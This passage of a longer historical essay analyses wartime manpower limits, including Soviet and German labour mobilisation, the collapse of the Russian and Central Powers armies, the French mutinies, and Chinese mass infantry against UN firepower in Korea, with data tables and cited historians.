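The Soviet defence industry needed surprisingly few extra people. It employed 50% more people in 1942 than in 1940 but produced 3.7 times as much. Its factories had adopted mass production before the war, and long runs of a few standard models cut the hours of work each tank or gun took.

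These workers depended on many others who mined the coal, made the steel, drove the trains and grew the food. Harrison estimates that 17.3 million people were supplying the army and navy directly or indirectly in 1942, or 1.6 for every soldier and sailor. Together with the forces, they made up 52 per cent of the working population.

The need for so many farm workers also limited the Soviet Union's advantage in population. Before the war, 57 per cent of Soviet workers were in farming, compared with 26 per cent in Germany and 6 per cent in Britain, and a Soviet farm worker produced only a third as much as a Soviet worker in other jobs.

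The Soviet government conscripted workers as well as soldiers. The historians Wendy Goldman and Donald Filtzer put the number of conscripted workers at some 15 million, according to Haynes in *The USSR Home Front and World War II*. They included teenage boys, men unfit for the army, girls, and women up to the age of 45 and later 50, according to *Filling the Gaps* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Many had to work far from home, so factories had to feed, house and care for them. Women had normally done this work within the family, according to Military History Now's *Life and Death on Stalin's Home Front* (2021). One factory in Chapaevsk had 40 spoons for 1,400 workers.

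Many conscripted workers ran away or never arrived. Haynes cites an estimate that in 1943 the economy received only a little over half of the workers the state had mobilized for it, and that even the defence industries got 30 per cent fewer than they were allocated. Some factories that the government had moved east in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

The army also had to give men back, transferring 3.6 million people to industry and other departments over the whole war. In early 1945 it asked for more men from industry, which casts doubt on Bilić's claim that it no longer needed to take men from the economy after 1942 and had a surplus by 1944.

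### Food and Lend-Lease

Soviet farm output in 1942 was about 40 per cent of its 1940 level. Much of the best land was under occupation, and the army had taken men, horses and tractors from the rest. By 1943 women made up 73 per cent of collective farmers. On one farm near Moscow, eight or ten women would harness themselves to a plough and pull it.

Collective farms gave the Soviet state control of the harvest, which let it feed the army and the war workers first. Everyone else had to manage on what remained. Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*, thinks that hunger and hardship killed at least 2,000 civilians on an average day in 1942, many of them in labour camps and besieged Leningrad. He also thinks that by the end of that year the Soviet Union could not have kept up the same effort for more than a few months.

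Victories relieved the strain by recovering land and people. Allied aid, most of it American Lend-Lease, also helped, adding about 5 per cent to Soviet resources in 1942 and 10 per cent in each of 1943 and 1944. The aid in 1943 was worth as much as the output of nearly 6 million average Soviet workers.

The Red Army fought mainly with Soviet weapons but came to rely on imported vehicles, radios, fuel and food. The United States sent roughly 400,000 trucks and jeeps, more than Soviet factories built during the war. These imports let Soviet vehicle plants concentrate on tanks and self-propelled guns. The United States also sent over 4 million tons of food, enough to give 12 million soldiers roughly a kilogram a day for a year. Much of it was tinned meat, fat and sugar, which Soviet farms were least able to provide.

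The number of Soviet workers behind each soldier fell from 1.6 in 1942 to 1.1 in 1943 and 0.9 in 1944. Imports account for part of this fall and higher productivity for the rest. Allied aid came too late to explain how the Soviet Union survived 1941, and it was still small in 1942. Harrison considers it necessary for the great offensives that began in 1943.

### Exemptions in the Confederacy and imperial Germany

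The Confederacy exempted railwaymen, ironworkers, millers and many officials from its draft. In October 1862 it also exempted one white man, either the owner or an overseer, for each plantation with at least twenty enslaved people, and it later lowered the number to fifteen. It wanted to keep food production going and prevent escapes and revolts. The law kept only a few thousand men out of the army. It did more damage to morale, because poorer soldiers had often left farms with nobody to work them. In February 1864 the Confederate Congress ended most industrial exemptions and let the army assign soldiers to essential work instead.

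Germany exempted far more men in the First World War. Hindenburg and Ludendorff took over the high command in August 1916, during the Battle of the Somme, when the Entente was firing far more shells than Germany could. They demanded twice as many shells and three times as many guns and machine guns by the following spring, a plan that became known as the Hindenburg Programme.

To find workers, the German government passed the Auxiliary Service Law in December 1916, which made every man aged 17 to 60 who was not in the armed forces liable for war work. Parties close to the trade unions voted for the law in return for committees that could allow a worker to leave for a better-paid job, so firms continued to lose workers to one another. The law also produced few new workers, because most of the men it covered already had jobs. The army also deported about 60,000 Belgians to Germany, but stopped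 within months after international protests and poor results.

Most of the extra labour therefore had to come from the army. The number of exempted workers rose from about 1.2 million in the autumn of 1916 to 1.9 million in mid-1917 and more than 2 million in 1918. The 1918 total equalled about four annual classes of recruits, and many of the men were fit for the front. Germany was short of infantry in 1918 partly because it needed these men to make guns and shells.

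Germany made part of that sacrifice but did not get the weapons on time. Building new factories took steel, coal and railway wagons that existing factories needed, and the railways almost broke down in the winter of 1916–17. Arms production missed its targets for much of 1917.

### Forced labour in Germany, 1942–1944

In the Second World War Germany avoided part of the trade-off by forcing foreigners to do the work. The table gives the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's figures for the end of May, in millions.

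| | 1939 | 1942 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German men in civilian work | 24.5 | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| German women in civilian work | 14.6 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| Foreigners and prisoners of war | 0.3 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Armed forces | 1.4 | 8.6 | 9.1 |

Between 1942 and 1944 the number of German men in civilian work fell by 2.7 million, and the number of foreigners and prisoners rose by 2.9 million. Most of the newcomers were forced labourers, whom Fritz Sauckel's labour office rounded up across occupied Europe. By 1944 they made up a fifth of the workforce and nearly half of the workers on farms.

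Foreign workers could not replace every German man. Several million German men kept their reserved occupations, and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, resisted the army's attempts to take his skilled workers. Many of the foreigners were too hungry and ill to work well. Germany had also wasted many potential workers before it began to look for them. By February 1942 about 2 million of the 3.3 million Soviet soldiers it had captured were dead, mostly from starvation, cold and disease. From 1943 the territory from which Sauckel could take people shrank.

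### Britain's manpower budgets

In the winter of 1917–18, a British cabinet committee under Lloyd George ranked the claims on the country's remaining men. It put the navy and the air services first, followed by the production of ships, aircraft and tanks, then food and timber, and then the army's infantry. The army had asked for about 600,000 fit men. The committee offered 100,000, plus another 100,000 who were less fit.

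Army leaders had been warning of a shortage for months. *The Fall of France, X* (2012), a blog post based on documents in the British official history, summarizes a War Office forecast of November 1917 that the infantry would need 857,000 men to cover its existing shortage and future losses but would get only 478,000. Haig, who was asking for more men and so had reason to be pessimistic, replied that his battalions would be 40 per cent below strength by the end of March unless he broke up 15 divisions to fill the others. The army eventually cut most of its divisions from twelve infantry battalions to nine.

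The committee had good reasons for its order. German submarines were sinking the ships that brought Britain its food, and the Americans needed ships to reach France. But its decision left the infantry short of men when the Germans attacked in March 1918, and Parliament soon raised the maximum age for conscription to 50.

By July the new head of the army, Henry Wilson, wanted to solve the problem with weapons. He complained that the British had only one machine gun for every 90 rifles, while the French had one for every 52. He also wanted 35,000 men for tank units and would take them from the infantry if necessary.

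In the Second World War the British planned earlier and in more detail. From late 1942 the War Cabinet drew up manpower budgets, in which it compared the number of people the forces and industry asked for with the number available, and cut the requests to fit. Departments wanted more than a million extra people for 1944, although the workforce was about to shrink. Ministers refused most of this and planned on the assumption that Germany would be defeated by the end of 1944. By the middle of that year about 22 per cent of the workforce was in the forces and 33 per cent in civilian war work. The infantry ran short again, and in August Montgomery had to break up a division in Normandy to reinforce the others.

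### Ninety American divisions

The United States had about 25 million men fit for service but decided to stop at 90 divisions. Matloff's *The 90-Division Gamble* reports that in late 1942 officials thought the country could keep no more than 10.5 million people in uniform without serious damage to the economy. That was 7.8 per cent of the population, compared with 10.9 per cent already serving in Germany and 8.2 per cent in Britain. American planners accepted a lower share because they considered industrial output their country's greatest contribution to the alliance.

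In 1941 the U.S. Army first planned for 213 divisions, in case the Soviet Union collapsed. By June 1943 the Soviets had stopped the German advance and the Allies expected to win control of the air, so an army committee recommended forming no more that year beyond the 88 divisions the army already had. The committee still thought winning the war would take 100, and left the final number for later. Two light divisions brought the total to 90, and the army then shelved a plan for fifteen more in 1944 because it needed the men for bomber and supply units. More divisions would have been hard to use anyway. Only 13 went overseas in 1943, for lack of ships, ports and firm plans, and 60 were still in the United States at the end of the year.

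The limit on the whole army was 7.7 million people, or about 85,000 for each division, but a division itself had only about 14,000. The rest flew and maintained aircraft, moved supplies, trained recruits or replaced losses.

In May 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, feared a stalemate in France. The Germans had an estimated 56 divisions there, and the United States would have only 14 uncommitted divisions left at home. General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, replied that he was relying on air power, better-quality divisions and "Soviet numerical preponderance". The German offensive in the Ardennes that December drew the last divisions out of the United States, leaving no reserve there for another crisis. Matloff doubts that 90 divisions would have been enough if the Soviet and other Allied armies had not fought so well.

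The Soviet Union and the United States had in effect divided the work of fighting and production. On Harrison's figures, the Soviet Union had 15 per cent of the combined output of the three main Allies in 1943 and 46 per cent of their military personnel, while the United States had 68 per cent of the output and 35 per cent of the personnel.

### Why extra men needed extra weapons

Harrison estimates that the Soviet Union had about 1.5 times as many soldiers in 1942 as Germany had on the Eastern Front. It therefore needed about 1.5 times as many weapons as Germany supplied there to arm each soldier equally. It produced 3.3 times as many rifles and 3.5 times as many guns as Germany made available for that front. The ratio for tanks was only 1.2 that year, but it rose to 2.6 in 1943. The German figures are partly guesswork, because nobody knows exactly how much equipment went east.

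The Soviet Union fought Germany with total resources only about 70 per cent of Germany's by putting 61 per cent of its output into the war, which left civilians with too little to live on. Population alone would not have given the same result. In the autumn of 1941 the army already had too few weapons for its replacements. There would have been no rifles for another million recruits, and taking any of them from arms factories would have made the shortage worse.

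## Why did some states collapse while they still had men?

Russia mobilized more men than any other country in the First World War, and it was the first great power to leave the war. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, it put 15.8 million men into uniform, against Germany's 13.2 million and France's 7.9 million. Russia's total was about 9 per cent of its population, while France and Germany each mobilized close to 20 per cent of theirs. Russia therefore seems to have stopped fighting with most of its manpower unused.

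### How much of Russia's reserve was left?

The call-ups in the table come from running totals in *Labour (Russian Empire)*, and the losses come from *Between Acceptance and Refusal*, both published by 1914-1918-Online. The figure for 1914 includes the peacetime army.

| Year | Men called up | Prisoners and missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 5.1 million | 0.2 million |
| 1915 | 6.6 million | 1.4 million |
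| 1916 | 2.7 million | 1.5 million |
| 1917 | 0.6 million (to mid-year) | 0.6 million |

In 1916 Russia was still replacing its irrecoverable losses, though only just. Besides men captured or missing, it lost perhaps half a million dead and several hundred thousand disabled. In early 1917 it still had 6 to 6.5 million men at the front and about 1.5 million in the rear.

By mid-1917 Russia had called up 37 per cent of its men of working age, according to 1914-1918-Online, which left roughly 25 million outside the army. But Sumpf (2018), in *War Losses (Russian Empire)*, calls the "immense Russian reservoir" a cliché. He thinks Russia took only half the men fit for service but almost all those it could use, because the high command trusted few of the empire's non-Slavic peoples with weapons. Many of the remaining men were working on farms and in factories.

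Russia had almost run out of trained men much earlier. Before the war, barely a third of each age group had done military service, according to Far Outliers' *Russia's Military Manpower in 1917* (2021), an extract from a book by historian David Stevenson. The 4.5 million regulars and trained reservists who fought first had almost disappeared by autumn 1915. Militiamen with little training replaced them, and by the end of 1916 the army was taking in 4.2 million more men, most of them untrained.

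### From the call-up to the mutiny

Each new call-up in Russia took men the government had earlier thought it wiser to leave at home. In September 1915 it extended conscription to groups such as only sons, and riots broke out across the empire. In July 1916 it drafted Central Asians, whom it had always exempted, into labour battalions. The region rebelled, and the army had to send troops to fight a colonial war.

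That same month the government called up older militiamen who had never served, some of them over 40. The call-up came at harvest time, and after protests the government postponed it until the autumn. Tarasov (2021), in *A Protest Movement of Russia's Older Soldiers in the Summer of 1917*, found that the army then had only two age groups of these men left to call. The war minister advised against taking them, because they were physically weak and the farms needed them. By the agriculture ministry's count, the number of people working in the fields had already fallen from 18 million to 8 million.

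Russia probably still grew enough grain to feed itself, because the war had stopped its exports. But peasants had little reason to sell at the fixed price when there was almost nothing to buy with the money. The overloaded railways also could not carry enough of the grain they sold to the northern cities. The army ran short too. In the autumn of 1916 it cut bread rations by a third or more, and between October and December soldiers mutinied more than twenty times, according to Far Outliers.

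Petrograd, the capital, had a very large garrison made up mostly of reserve battalions, which trained replacements for the front. Many of the men were middle-aged or recovering from wounds, and some were strikers whom the government had conscripted as punishment. Two officers of one Guards reserve battalion recalled that their men thought mainly about their families and wanted to go home. The government was keeping much of its reserve in the city where it most needed loyal troops.

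On 8 March 1917 women who had spent the early morning queuing for bread marched through Petrograd, and workers joined them. On 11 March some soldiers obeyed orders to fire on the crowds. The next morning men of the Volynsky Guards, who had been among those firing, killed their commander and persuaded neighbouring regiments to join them. The high command sent troops from the front but recalled them when it realized how far the mutiny had spread. The army's senior generals advised the tsar to abdicate, and he did on 15 March.

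### How the Russian army came apart

Most Russian soldiers did not want Germany to win. Sanborn (2014) says in *Russian Empire* that they were willing to defend the country but not to conquer territory for it. They also wanted respect from their officers and a say in how the army was run. The Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies, had already told units to elect committees and give them control of the weapons. Officers now had to persuade their men to fight.

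By March 1917 the authorities had caught 195,000 deserters leaving the war zone, or about 6,000 a month since the war began. Over the next five months they caught another 170,000, about 34,000 a month. These figures exclude deserters who were not caught.

The new government also tried to repair the damage to farming. It sent soldiers over 40 home for the spring sowing, then ordered them back before the harvest because it was planning an offensive. About 10,000 of them marched through Petrograd in early July to demand more time. They argued that the country needed their grain, and that the army should first take the younger men who were avoiding the front. Soldiers in their thirties resented the older men's leave, because their own children were younger and their farms were often in a worse state.

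The offensive began at the end of June. The Russians had more men and guns than the enemy where they attacked, and they gained ground at first. Then many units refused to advance, and when the Germans counter-attacked, large parts of the front gave way. The Germans took Riga easily in September. In November the Bolsheviks seized power, promising peace. When negotiations broke down in February 1918, German troops advanced along the railways and met almost no resistance. Russia signed the peace treaty on 3 March.

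Russia's army was not short of men when it stopped fighting, but recruiting more men had helped to ruin it. By the autumn of 1916, another million recruits meant a million fewer people on farms and in factories, and many of the recruits made poor soldiers. The remaining reserve was therefore less useful than its size suggests.

### Austria-Hungary in 1918

Austria-Hungary mobilized about 8 million of its 52 million people. Its army included Germans, Hungarians, Czechs, Poles, Croats and several other nationalities, and for four years most of them fought. *The Military Collapse of the Central Powers* (1914-1918-Online, 2015) reports that by October 1918 they were hungry and tired of the war. On 16 October Emperor Charles announced that he would turn the Austrian half of the empire into a federation of national states. He hoped this would keep the empire together, but it gave soldiers new national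 councils to obey.

When the Italians attacked on 24 October, Austro-Hungarian troops of several nationalities held the mountain positions around Monte Grappa for days. The army was short of fit men by then, but it still had reserve divisions behind the front, and these refused to go into the line. Hungarian units demanded to go home because Bulgaria's surrender had left Hungary open to invasion. Within two weeks the army had ceased to exist, and the Italians had taken more than 300,000 prisoners. Many of them surrendered because their own command told them to stop fighting a day before the armistice took effect.

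### Did German soldiers strike or surrender?

The German army lost men faster than it could replace them in 1918, but historians disagree about whether its soldiers also stopped fighting. *The Military Collapse of the German Empire* (Deist, 1996) argues that they went on a "covert strike". After the spring offensives failed, men slipped away from troop trains, stayed behind the lines or delayed returning from hospital. They did not confront their officers, so there was no open mutiny at the front. Deist estimates that between 750,000 and a million men shirked in the last months.

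Watson (2014), in *The German collapse in 1918*, thinks that most front-line units stayed under their officers' control until the end. The shirkers were mainly in the rear, and estimates of their number are little more than guesses. In his view, the army collapsed because exhausted soldiers saw that they could not win and surrendered in groups. Junior officers, just as tired, often arranged the surrender. The Allies took about 385,000 prisoners between mid-July and the armistice. History Ireland's *How the Central Powers were defeated, July–November 1918* notes that they captured more than 16,000 of these on the first day at Amiens, which convinced German commanders that their men's fighting spirit was breaking.

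If Deist is right, Germany had enough missing soldiers to refill its battalions, and it was short of men partly because soldiers disobeyed. Watson's explanation is that men gave up largely because they were outnumbered and had no relief, which would mean that a lack of manpower still caused the collapse.

| Evidence | If the army lacks men | If soldiers have lost the will to fight |
|---|---|---|
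| Missing soldiers | dead, disabled or never recruited | alive in the rear, at home or in captivity |
| Units at full strength | keep fighting | refuse to attack |
| Losses in battle | mostly dead and wounded | mostly unwounded prisoners |
| Better food, rest or news | makes little difference | brings many men back to duty |

Russia in 1917 fits the last column on the first three tests. Germany is harder to classify. Its many unwounded prisoners suggest a loss of will, but an undermanned battalion is also easier to surround. Officers surrendered with their men, which is better evidence for Watson's account, because strikers would have had to leave their officers behind or overrule them. The two accounts may also describe different parts of the army, with Deist's shirkers in the rear and Watson's tired companies at the front.

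### Why the French army recovered

The French army mutinied within weeks of the Petrograd garrison, although France had used up a far larger share of its manpower than Russia. General Nivelle had promised to break through the German lines within two days. He attacked on 16 April 1917 and lost more than 100,000 men in ten days for very little ground. From late April soldiers began refusing to return to the attack. The unrest affected about half the army's divisions, but probably only 30,000 to 40,000 men took part directly. Most of them were willing to hold their trenches. They wanted leave, better food and an end to hopeless offensives, and some demanded peace.

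Pétain, who replaced Nivelle in May, used both punishment and concessions. Courts-martial convicted about 3,400 men and sentenced more than 500 to death, but the army executed only about 50. Pétain gave soldiers regular leave, improved their food and rest camps, and stopped the large offensives. He said he would wait for tanks and the Americans. In October the French won at Malmaison by attacking on a narrow front with an enormous amount of artillery.

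Russian soldiers received much larger concessions that year, but their army still collapsed. Pétain changed what officers asked of their men and gave up the attacks the men objected to. In Russia, the Petrograd Soviet weakened officers' authority, and the government launched a new offensive. French soldiers also had stronger reasons to keep fighting, because the Germans were on French soil, the government in Paris was still functioning, and American entry into the war made victory seem possible. Russian peasants in Galicia were fighting far from home for a government that could not feed Petrograd.

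### Why the Red Army held

In the year to mid-1942, the Red Army irrecoverably lost about 4.6 million men, more than the tsar's army lost in any comparable period. The army as a whole kept fighting, although many soldiers surrendered in 1941. Encirclement explains many but not all of those surrenders.

Coercion is the best-known explanation. In August 1941 Stalin ordered the arrest of the families of officers who surrendered. The NKVD, the Soviet security police, reported that by 10 October it had detained 657,000 soldiers who were away from their units. It shot about 10,000 of them and sent more than 630,000 back to the army. On 28 July 1942, as the Germans advanced towards Stalingrad, Stalin issued Order No. 227, known as "Not a step back". It set up penal units for soldiers who had broken discipline and required each army to place three to five detachments of up to 200 men behind unreliable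 divisions. From August to mid-October these detachments stopped about 141,000 men, shot 1,200 and returned 131,000 to duty.

These figures show that the detachments mainly collected stragglers. By making it much harder for retreating soldiers to desert, they kept hundreds of thousands of men in the army. But the Red Army had stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941, more than seven months before Order No. 227, so the order cannot explain how the army survived its first and worst crisis. Coercion also requires people willing to carry it out. In March 1917, the tsar's generals had the authority to execute mutineers but could not find enough soldiers in Petrograd willing to act against them.

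German conduct gave Soviet soldiers another reason to fight. Most of the Russians Germany captured in the First World War survived, but most of the Soviet soldiers it captured in 1941 soon died. Soldiers heard about this from men who had escaped, and as the army advanced they saw what the occupiers had done to villages. Fear of captivity probably helps explain why far fewer Soviet soldiers were captured after 1942, but the army was also avoiding encirclement by then, so nobody can say how much the fear mattered.

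In 1917, bread queues in Petrograd set off a revolution. In the winter of 1941–42 the same city, by then called Leningrad, was under siege, and hunger killed hundreds of thousands of its people without causing a revolt. The Soviet secret police were much stronger than the tsar's, and the state controlled almost all the food. People also had good reason to believe that surrender would not save them.

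Belief in victory is harder to assess, because soldiers become more confident when their army is winning. The success outside Moscow at least showed Soviet soldiers that they could beat the Germans, while Soviet losses were still terrible. Russian soldiers had a comparable success in June 1916, when General Brusilov's offensive broke the Austro-Hungarian front. Their mood improved for a few months, then fell sharply after further attacks brought huge losses without ending the war.

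### The willingness to suffer

The political scientist Steven Rosen argued in 1972 that power in war has two parts: the ability to hurt the enemy and the willingness to suffer. A weaker side can win if it is willing to suffer more. In the exhaustion formula, a state stops fighting when its losses reach its reserve or the most it will tolerate, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a large state has a reserve of 9 million men but will accept only 2 million losses, while its enemy has a reserve of 3 million and will accept 2.5 million. If each has a net loss of 1 million men a year, the large state gives up after two years with 7 million men left, while its enemy could have continued for another six months. The break-even exchange ratio then depends on the losses each side will accept, so the large state can lose only 0.8 men for each enemy loss, instead of the 3 its reserves would allow.

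*The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) treats war as a form of bargaining in which both sides suffer losses. In the model, two states can fight even when each knows the other's strength exactly, because each can get a better settlement by inflicting losses on the other.

Russia, France and the Soviet Union clearly differed in how much they would bear. Russia's war dead came to about 1 per cent of its population. France had lost more than 2 per cent by the time of the mutinies, and the Soviet Union lost a similar share in dead, missing and captured in its first year of war. But such comparisons can't easily test Rosen's theory, because a state's tolerance becomes visible only when it gives up, and anyone can then say that it collapsed because its tolerance was low. The theory would be more useful if a state's endurance could be predicted from something known beforehand, such as whether its home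 country had been invaded. Invasion fits the endurance of France and the Soviet Union fairly well. Russia fits less well, because it collapsed even though Germany had occupied Poland and Lithuania by 1915, though most Russian soldiers came from elsewhere.

Deaths are also an incomplete measure of suffering. The women who marched in Petrograd were protesting about bread, and the older soldiers were worried about their farms.

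### Inequality within armies

Another political scientist, Jason Lyall, argues in *Divided Armies* (2020) that states which mistreat some of their ethnic groups have weaker armies, a theory that can be tested with evidence from before a war. ISSF's *Roundtable 12 11* explains that soldiers from the mistreated groups are less willing to fight, and that commanders who distrust them make choices that weaken the army further.

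Lyall measures this with a military inequality coefficient:

coefficient = p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … + pₙtₙ

Here p is each ethnic group's share of the army's soldiers, and t is how the state treated that group before the war: 0 for full citizenship, 0.5 for discrimination and 1 for violent repression. If 60 per cent of an army are full citizens, 30 per cent face discrimination and 10 per cent come from a repressed group, the coefficient is 0.25. In an interview for EGAP's *Q&A with Members*, Lyall cites the Mahdist state in Sudan, which Britain invaded in 1896. Nearly two thirds of its soldiers came from groups that its ruler had repressed, so its coefficient was around two thirds or higher. Many deserted or changed sides, and the army killed some of its own men to make the rest fight.

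Lyall's data cover about 250 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, with 825 observations of a state or other force at war, according to NDU Press. His main finding, according to the publisher's summary on Hoopla, is that armies with more inequality had higher rates of desertion, side-switching and casualties, and used more coercion against their own soldiers. Lyall measures how states treated each group before the war, so poor performance in the war cannot have caused the inequality.

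Austria-Hungary is a weaker example of collapse through ethnic inequality than it looks, because Hungarians, one of its two dominant peoples, were among the first to leave. Fear for their own country mattered more to them than their status in the army. Russia fits even less well, because the decisive mutiny began among soldiers in the capital who were mostly ethnic Russians. Their grievances were about land, food and the way officers treated peasants, which a measure based on ethnic groups misses. Ethnic inequality did turn the Central Asian draft into a revolt, though, and it shrank Russia's reserve because the government would not arm many of its subjects.

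The Soviet Union had deported or violently repressed several of its peoples before 1941, and its army showed most of the problems Lyall would expect. It suffered heavy casualties and mass surrenders, and it used detachments to stop men from fleeing. Perhaps a million Soviet citizens served with the German forces. The Soviet Union still won, partly because it had enough people to replace those it lost. Lyall's theory explains the heavy Soviet losses better than the victory.

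## When has firepower stopped a larger army?

China in 1950 and Iran in the 1980s sent masses of infantry against better-armed enemies with far smaller populations. Their soldiers kept attacking despite heavy losses, so a mutiny like Russia's in 1917 can't explain why neither country won. By the spring of 1951, China had the larger army in Korea as well as the larger population. Iran had three times as many people as Iraq, but its army was never much larger than Iraq's and was much smaller by the end of the war.

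### China's victories in the winter of 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. A United Nations force, mostly American and South Korean, drove the invaders back and was approaching the Chinese border by October. China had about 550 million people. According to Li in *China's War for Korea*, it also had the largest army in the world, with 5.4 million men, compared with 1.5 million in the American armed forces. Chinese commanders hoped that numbers would make up for old weapons and a lack of air support.

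About 300,000 Chinese soldiers had entered Korea by early November, and nearly 450,000 by the end of the month. American aircraft missed the first arrivals because they marched at night, hid during the day and had no trucks to raise dust. The table gives Li's figures, which come from Chinese sources.

| Campaign | Chinese losses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October – 5 November 1950 | 10,000 | Halted the UN advance |
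| 25 November – 24 December 1950 | more than 80,000 | Recovered most of North Korea |
| 31 December 1950 – 8 January 1951 | 8,500 (including North Koreans) | Captured Seoul |
| 25 January – 21 April 1951 | 42,000 | Lost Seoul again |
| 22 April – 10 June 1951 | 85,000 | Failed to retake Seoul and lost ground |

In late November 380,000 Chinese faced 220,000 UN troops, who were advancing in separate columns along valley roads. The Chinese walked through the hills at night and set up roadblocks behind the UN columns. UN units that found the enemy in their rear usually retreated, and they could make little use of their heavy weapons while retreating.

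The same methods worked less well against troops who held their positions. At the Chosin Reservoir, 100,000 Chinese surrounded parts of two American divisions. The marines in these divisions formed defensive perimeters, built an airstrip to bring in ammunition, and fought their way out. The Chinese lost 40,000 men there in three weeks, many to the cold.

In January the Chinese took Seoul but had to stop soon afterwards. Food sent from China met only a quarter of the troops' needs. In *Restoring the Balance*, a US Army history, McGrath says that the Chinese had no shortage of men and that supply problems, not casualties, ended their advance. By his figures, the UN then had more than 400,000 troops facing about 290,000 communist troops, so China's huge population had not yet given it the larger army at the front.

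In February three Chinese divisions surrounded about 5,000 American and French soldiers at Chipyong-ni, a road junction east of Seoul. General Ridgway, the UN ground commander, ordered them to hold it. Aircraft dropped supplies and kept the Chinese from attacking by day, and artillery broke up their attacks at night. The defenders lost 404 men before a relief column of tanks arrived. Captured documents later showed that the Chinese had lost at least 5,000.

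### The spring offensives of 1951

By mid-April China had 950,000 men in Korea and North Korea had 340,000. Li puts UN ground forces at 340,000, which would give the communists an advantage of 3.8 to 1. UN intelligence estimated the communist armies at only 739,000. If that estimate and McGrath's higher count of UN troops are both right, the advantage was about 1.8 to 1.

Peng Dehuai, the Chinese commander, attacked on 22 April, hoping to capture Seoul as a May Day gift for Mao. The Chinese had been preparing airfields in North Korea to support the attack, but American bombers wrecked them in the days before it. Peng's soldiers would again move mostly at night and on foot, carrying about a week's supplies.

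On the first night a South Korean division fled and left a wide gap beside the American marines. According to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Spring Offensive*, a Chinese division had most of the night to get behind the marines through the gap. It attacked their front instead, because it either did not know about the gap or could not change direction in time. Infantry without vehicles or good communications could break through a line more easily than it could exploit the gap.

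UN forces had also changed how they retreated. The corps defending Seoul moved back in short steps and in daylight, so its guns could fire on any Chinese who followed. The Chinese still caught some units and destroyed a British battalion, the Gloucesters, which lost 20 killed, 35 wounded and 575 missing. But the battalion's resistance disrupted the timetable of the Chinese attack.

By the end of April the UN had given up about 35 miles in the west but still held Seoul. *Battle for Seoul*, a chapter of the US Army's official history (Mossman, *Ebb and Flow*, 1990, on Korean War Online), reports that the latest prisoners had one day's rations or none. They had found little food locally, and air attacks had stopped their supplies. Some commanders gave orders no more precise than "go to Seoul."

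UN headquarters in Tokyo estimated that the enemy had lost 75,000 to 80,000 killed and wounded in eight days. Mossman doubts that anyone can verify such figures. The US Army's divisions lost 314 killed and 1,600 wounded, about half as many as in a comparable period in November. These American figures exclude the marines and all allied troops.

On 16 May Peng tried again farther east, where steep mountains and poor roads limited the use of American tanks and guns. His troops routed two South Korean divisions by blocking the only road behind them. General Van Fleet, who had taken over the UN ground forces from Ridgway, had authorized his artillery to fire five times its normal daily amount, or 300 shells for each light howitzer. On 18 May the corps under the heaviest attack fired 41,350 shells, weighing almost 1,200 tons. Korean War Online's *Battle Below the Soyang* describes how radar-guided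 bombers also hit Chinese troops at night, some within 400 yards of the front, so darkness no longer gave them much protection.

On one hill, an American company stayed in its bunkers, let the Chinese into its position and called in artillery on it. The Chinese left about 800 dead there. Prisoners captured that spring mostly rejected their army's doctrine of "man over weapons". They thought superior numbers could defeat a better-armed enemy only if the difference in weapons was not too great.

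The UN forces counter-attacked in strength on 23 May, seven days after the Chinese attack began, because they expected the Chinese to be running out of the supplies they had carried. Li says that nine tenths of the Chinese force had almost no food or ammunition left. Peng had expected at least ten days to regroup. His men could not move safely by day, so American tanks overtook many of them. One division lost more than 8,000 of its 12,000 men, including 5,000 captured.

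The spring offensive failed partly because the UN army stayed close enough to attack the Chinese when they ran out of supplies. In the winter, it had retreated before they ran out. Losses alone do not explain the failure. By Li's figures, China lost only slightly more men in the spring offensive than in its victory of November and December, and its army was now twice as large. The official Chinese count may be too low, however, since McGrath puts communist losses from April to early July at more than 200,000, including North Koreans.

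### Why neither side won in Korea

The UN army could probably have advanced farther in June 1951, but its governments did not want a larger war with China. President Truman had already decided to accept a ceasefire near the 38th parallel, the old border, and the army stopped on good defensive ground slightly north of it. The UN forces were no longer trying to conquer North Korea. Time magazine wrote that retreating and inflicting casualties gave them no hope of winning, which was true if winning meant conquest.

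China gave up its own hope of driving the UN out of Korea. *Chinese People's Volunteers in the Korean War* argues that from then on Beijing could achieve its aims by avoiding defeat, and that a wider war might have spread to Chinese territory. Chinese troops dug tunnels along the front for protection from shelling. China bought Soviet weapons for 60 infantry divisions and built supply depots that served every unit in an area. American aircraft attacked the supply routes with mixed success, but an army that stayed in one place could build up stocks between attacks.

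In autumn 1952, UN forces attacked two small hills at Triangle Hill in Korea after intense shelling. They repeatedly took the surface by day, and the Chinese came out of their tunnels and recovered it at night. The Chinese lost 11,400 men but kept most of the ground. By December, China had 1.45 million men in Korea. Once it had better supplies and shelter, it had enough men to hold a line, though not to drive UN forces out of Korea.

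Estimates of Chinese losses vary widely. Li gives 152,000 dead, 383,000 wounded, 4,000 missing and 21,300 captured, plus another 450,000 hospitalised. Anzac Portal's *Aftermath of the war*, an Australian government page, gives 183,108 dead. The UN Command claimed 422,612 killed, according to Korean War Educator, which does not vouch for the number. StrategyPage (2000) cites American estimates of 700,000 to more than a million dead and wounded but says the official Chinese figures are probably nearer the truth. That judgement is sound, because the high estimates rest largely on what UN troops believed they had hit. Even the UN Command's figure would have been less than a tenth of one per cent of China's population, so China was not close to running out of men.

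### Iran's volunteers

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, when Iran had about 39 million people and Iraq 13 million. Each had roughly 240,000 men in its regular forces. Iran's army was in disorder after the 1979 revolution, which had removed many of its officers and cut off American spare parts for its weapons.

Iran made up for this with volunteers. The Revolutionary Guards, or Pasdaran, were a separate army loyal to the new religious leadership. They ran the Basij, a mass militia that recruited teenagers and older men through mosques, schools and workplaces. Many of these volunteers trained for only a few weeks and served for about three months. Basij units often led attacks, sometimes across minefields, and better-trained Pasdaran or regular troops followed.

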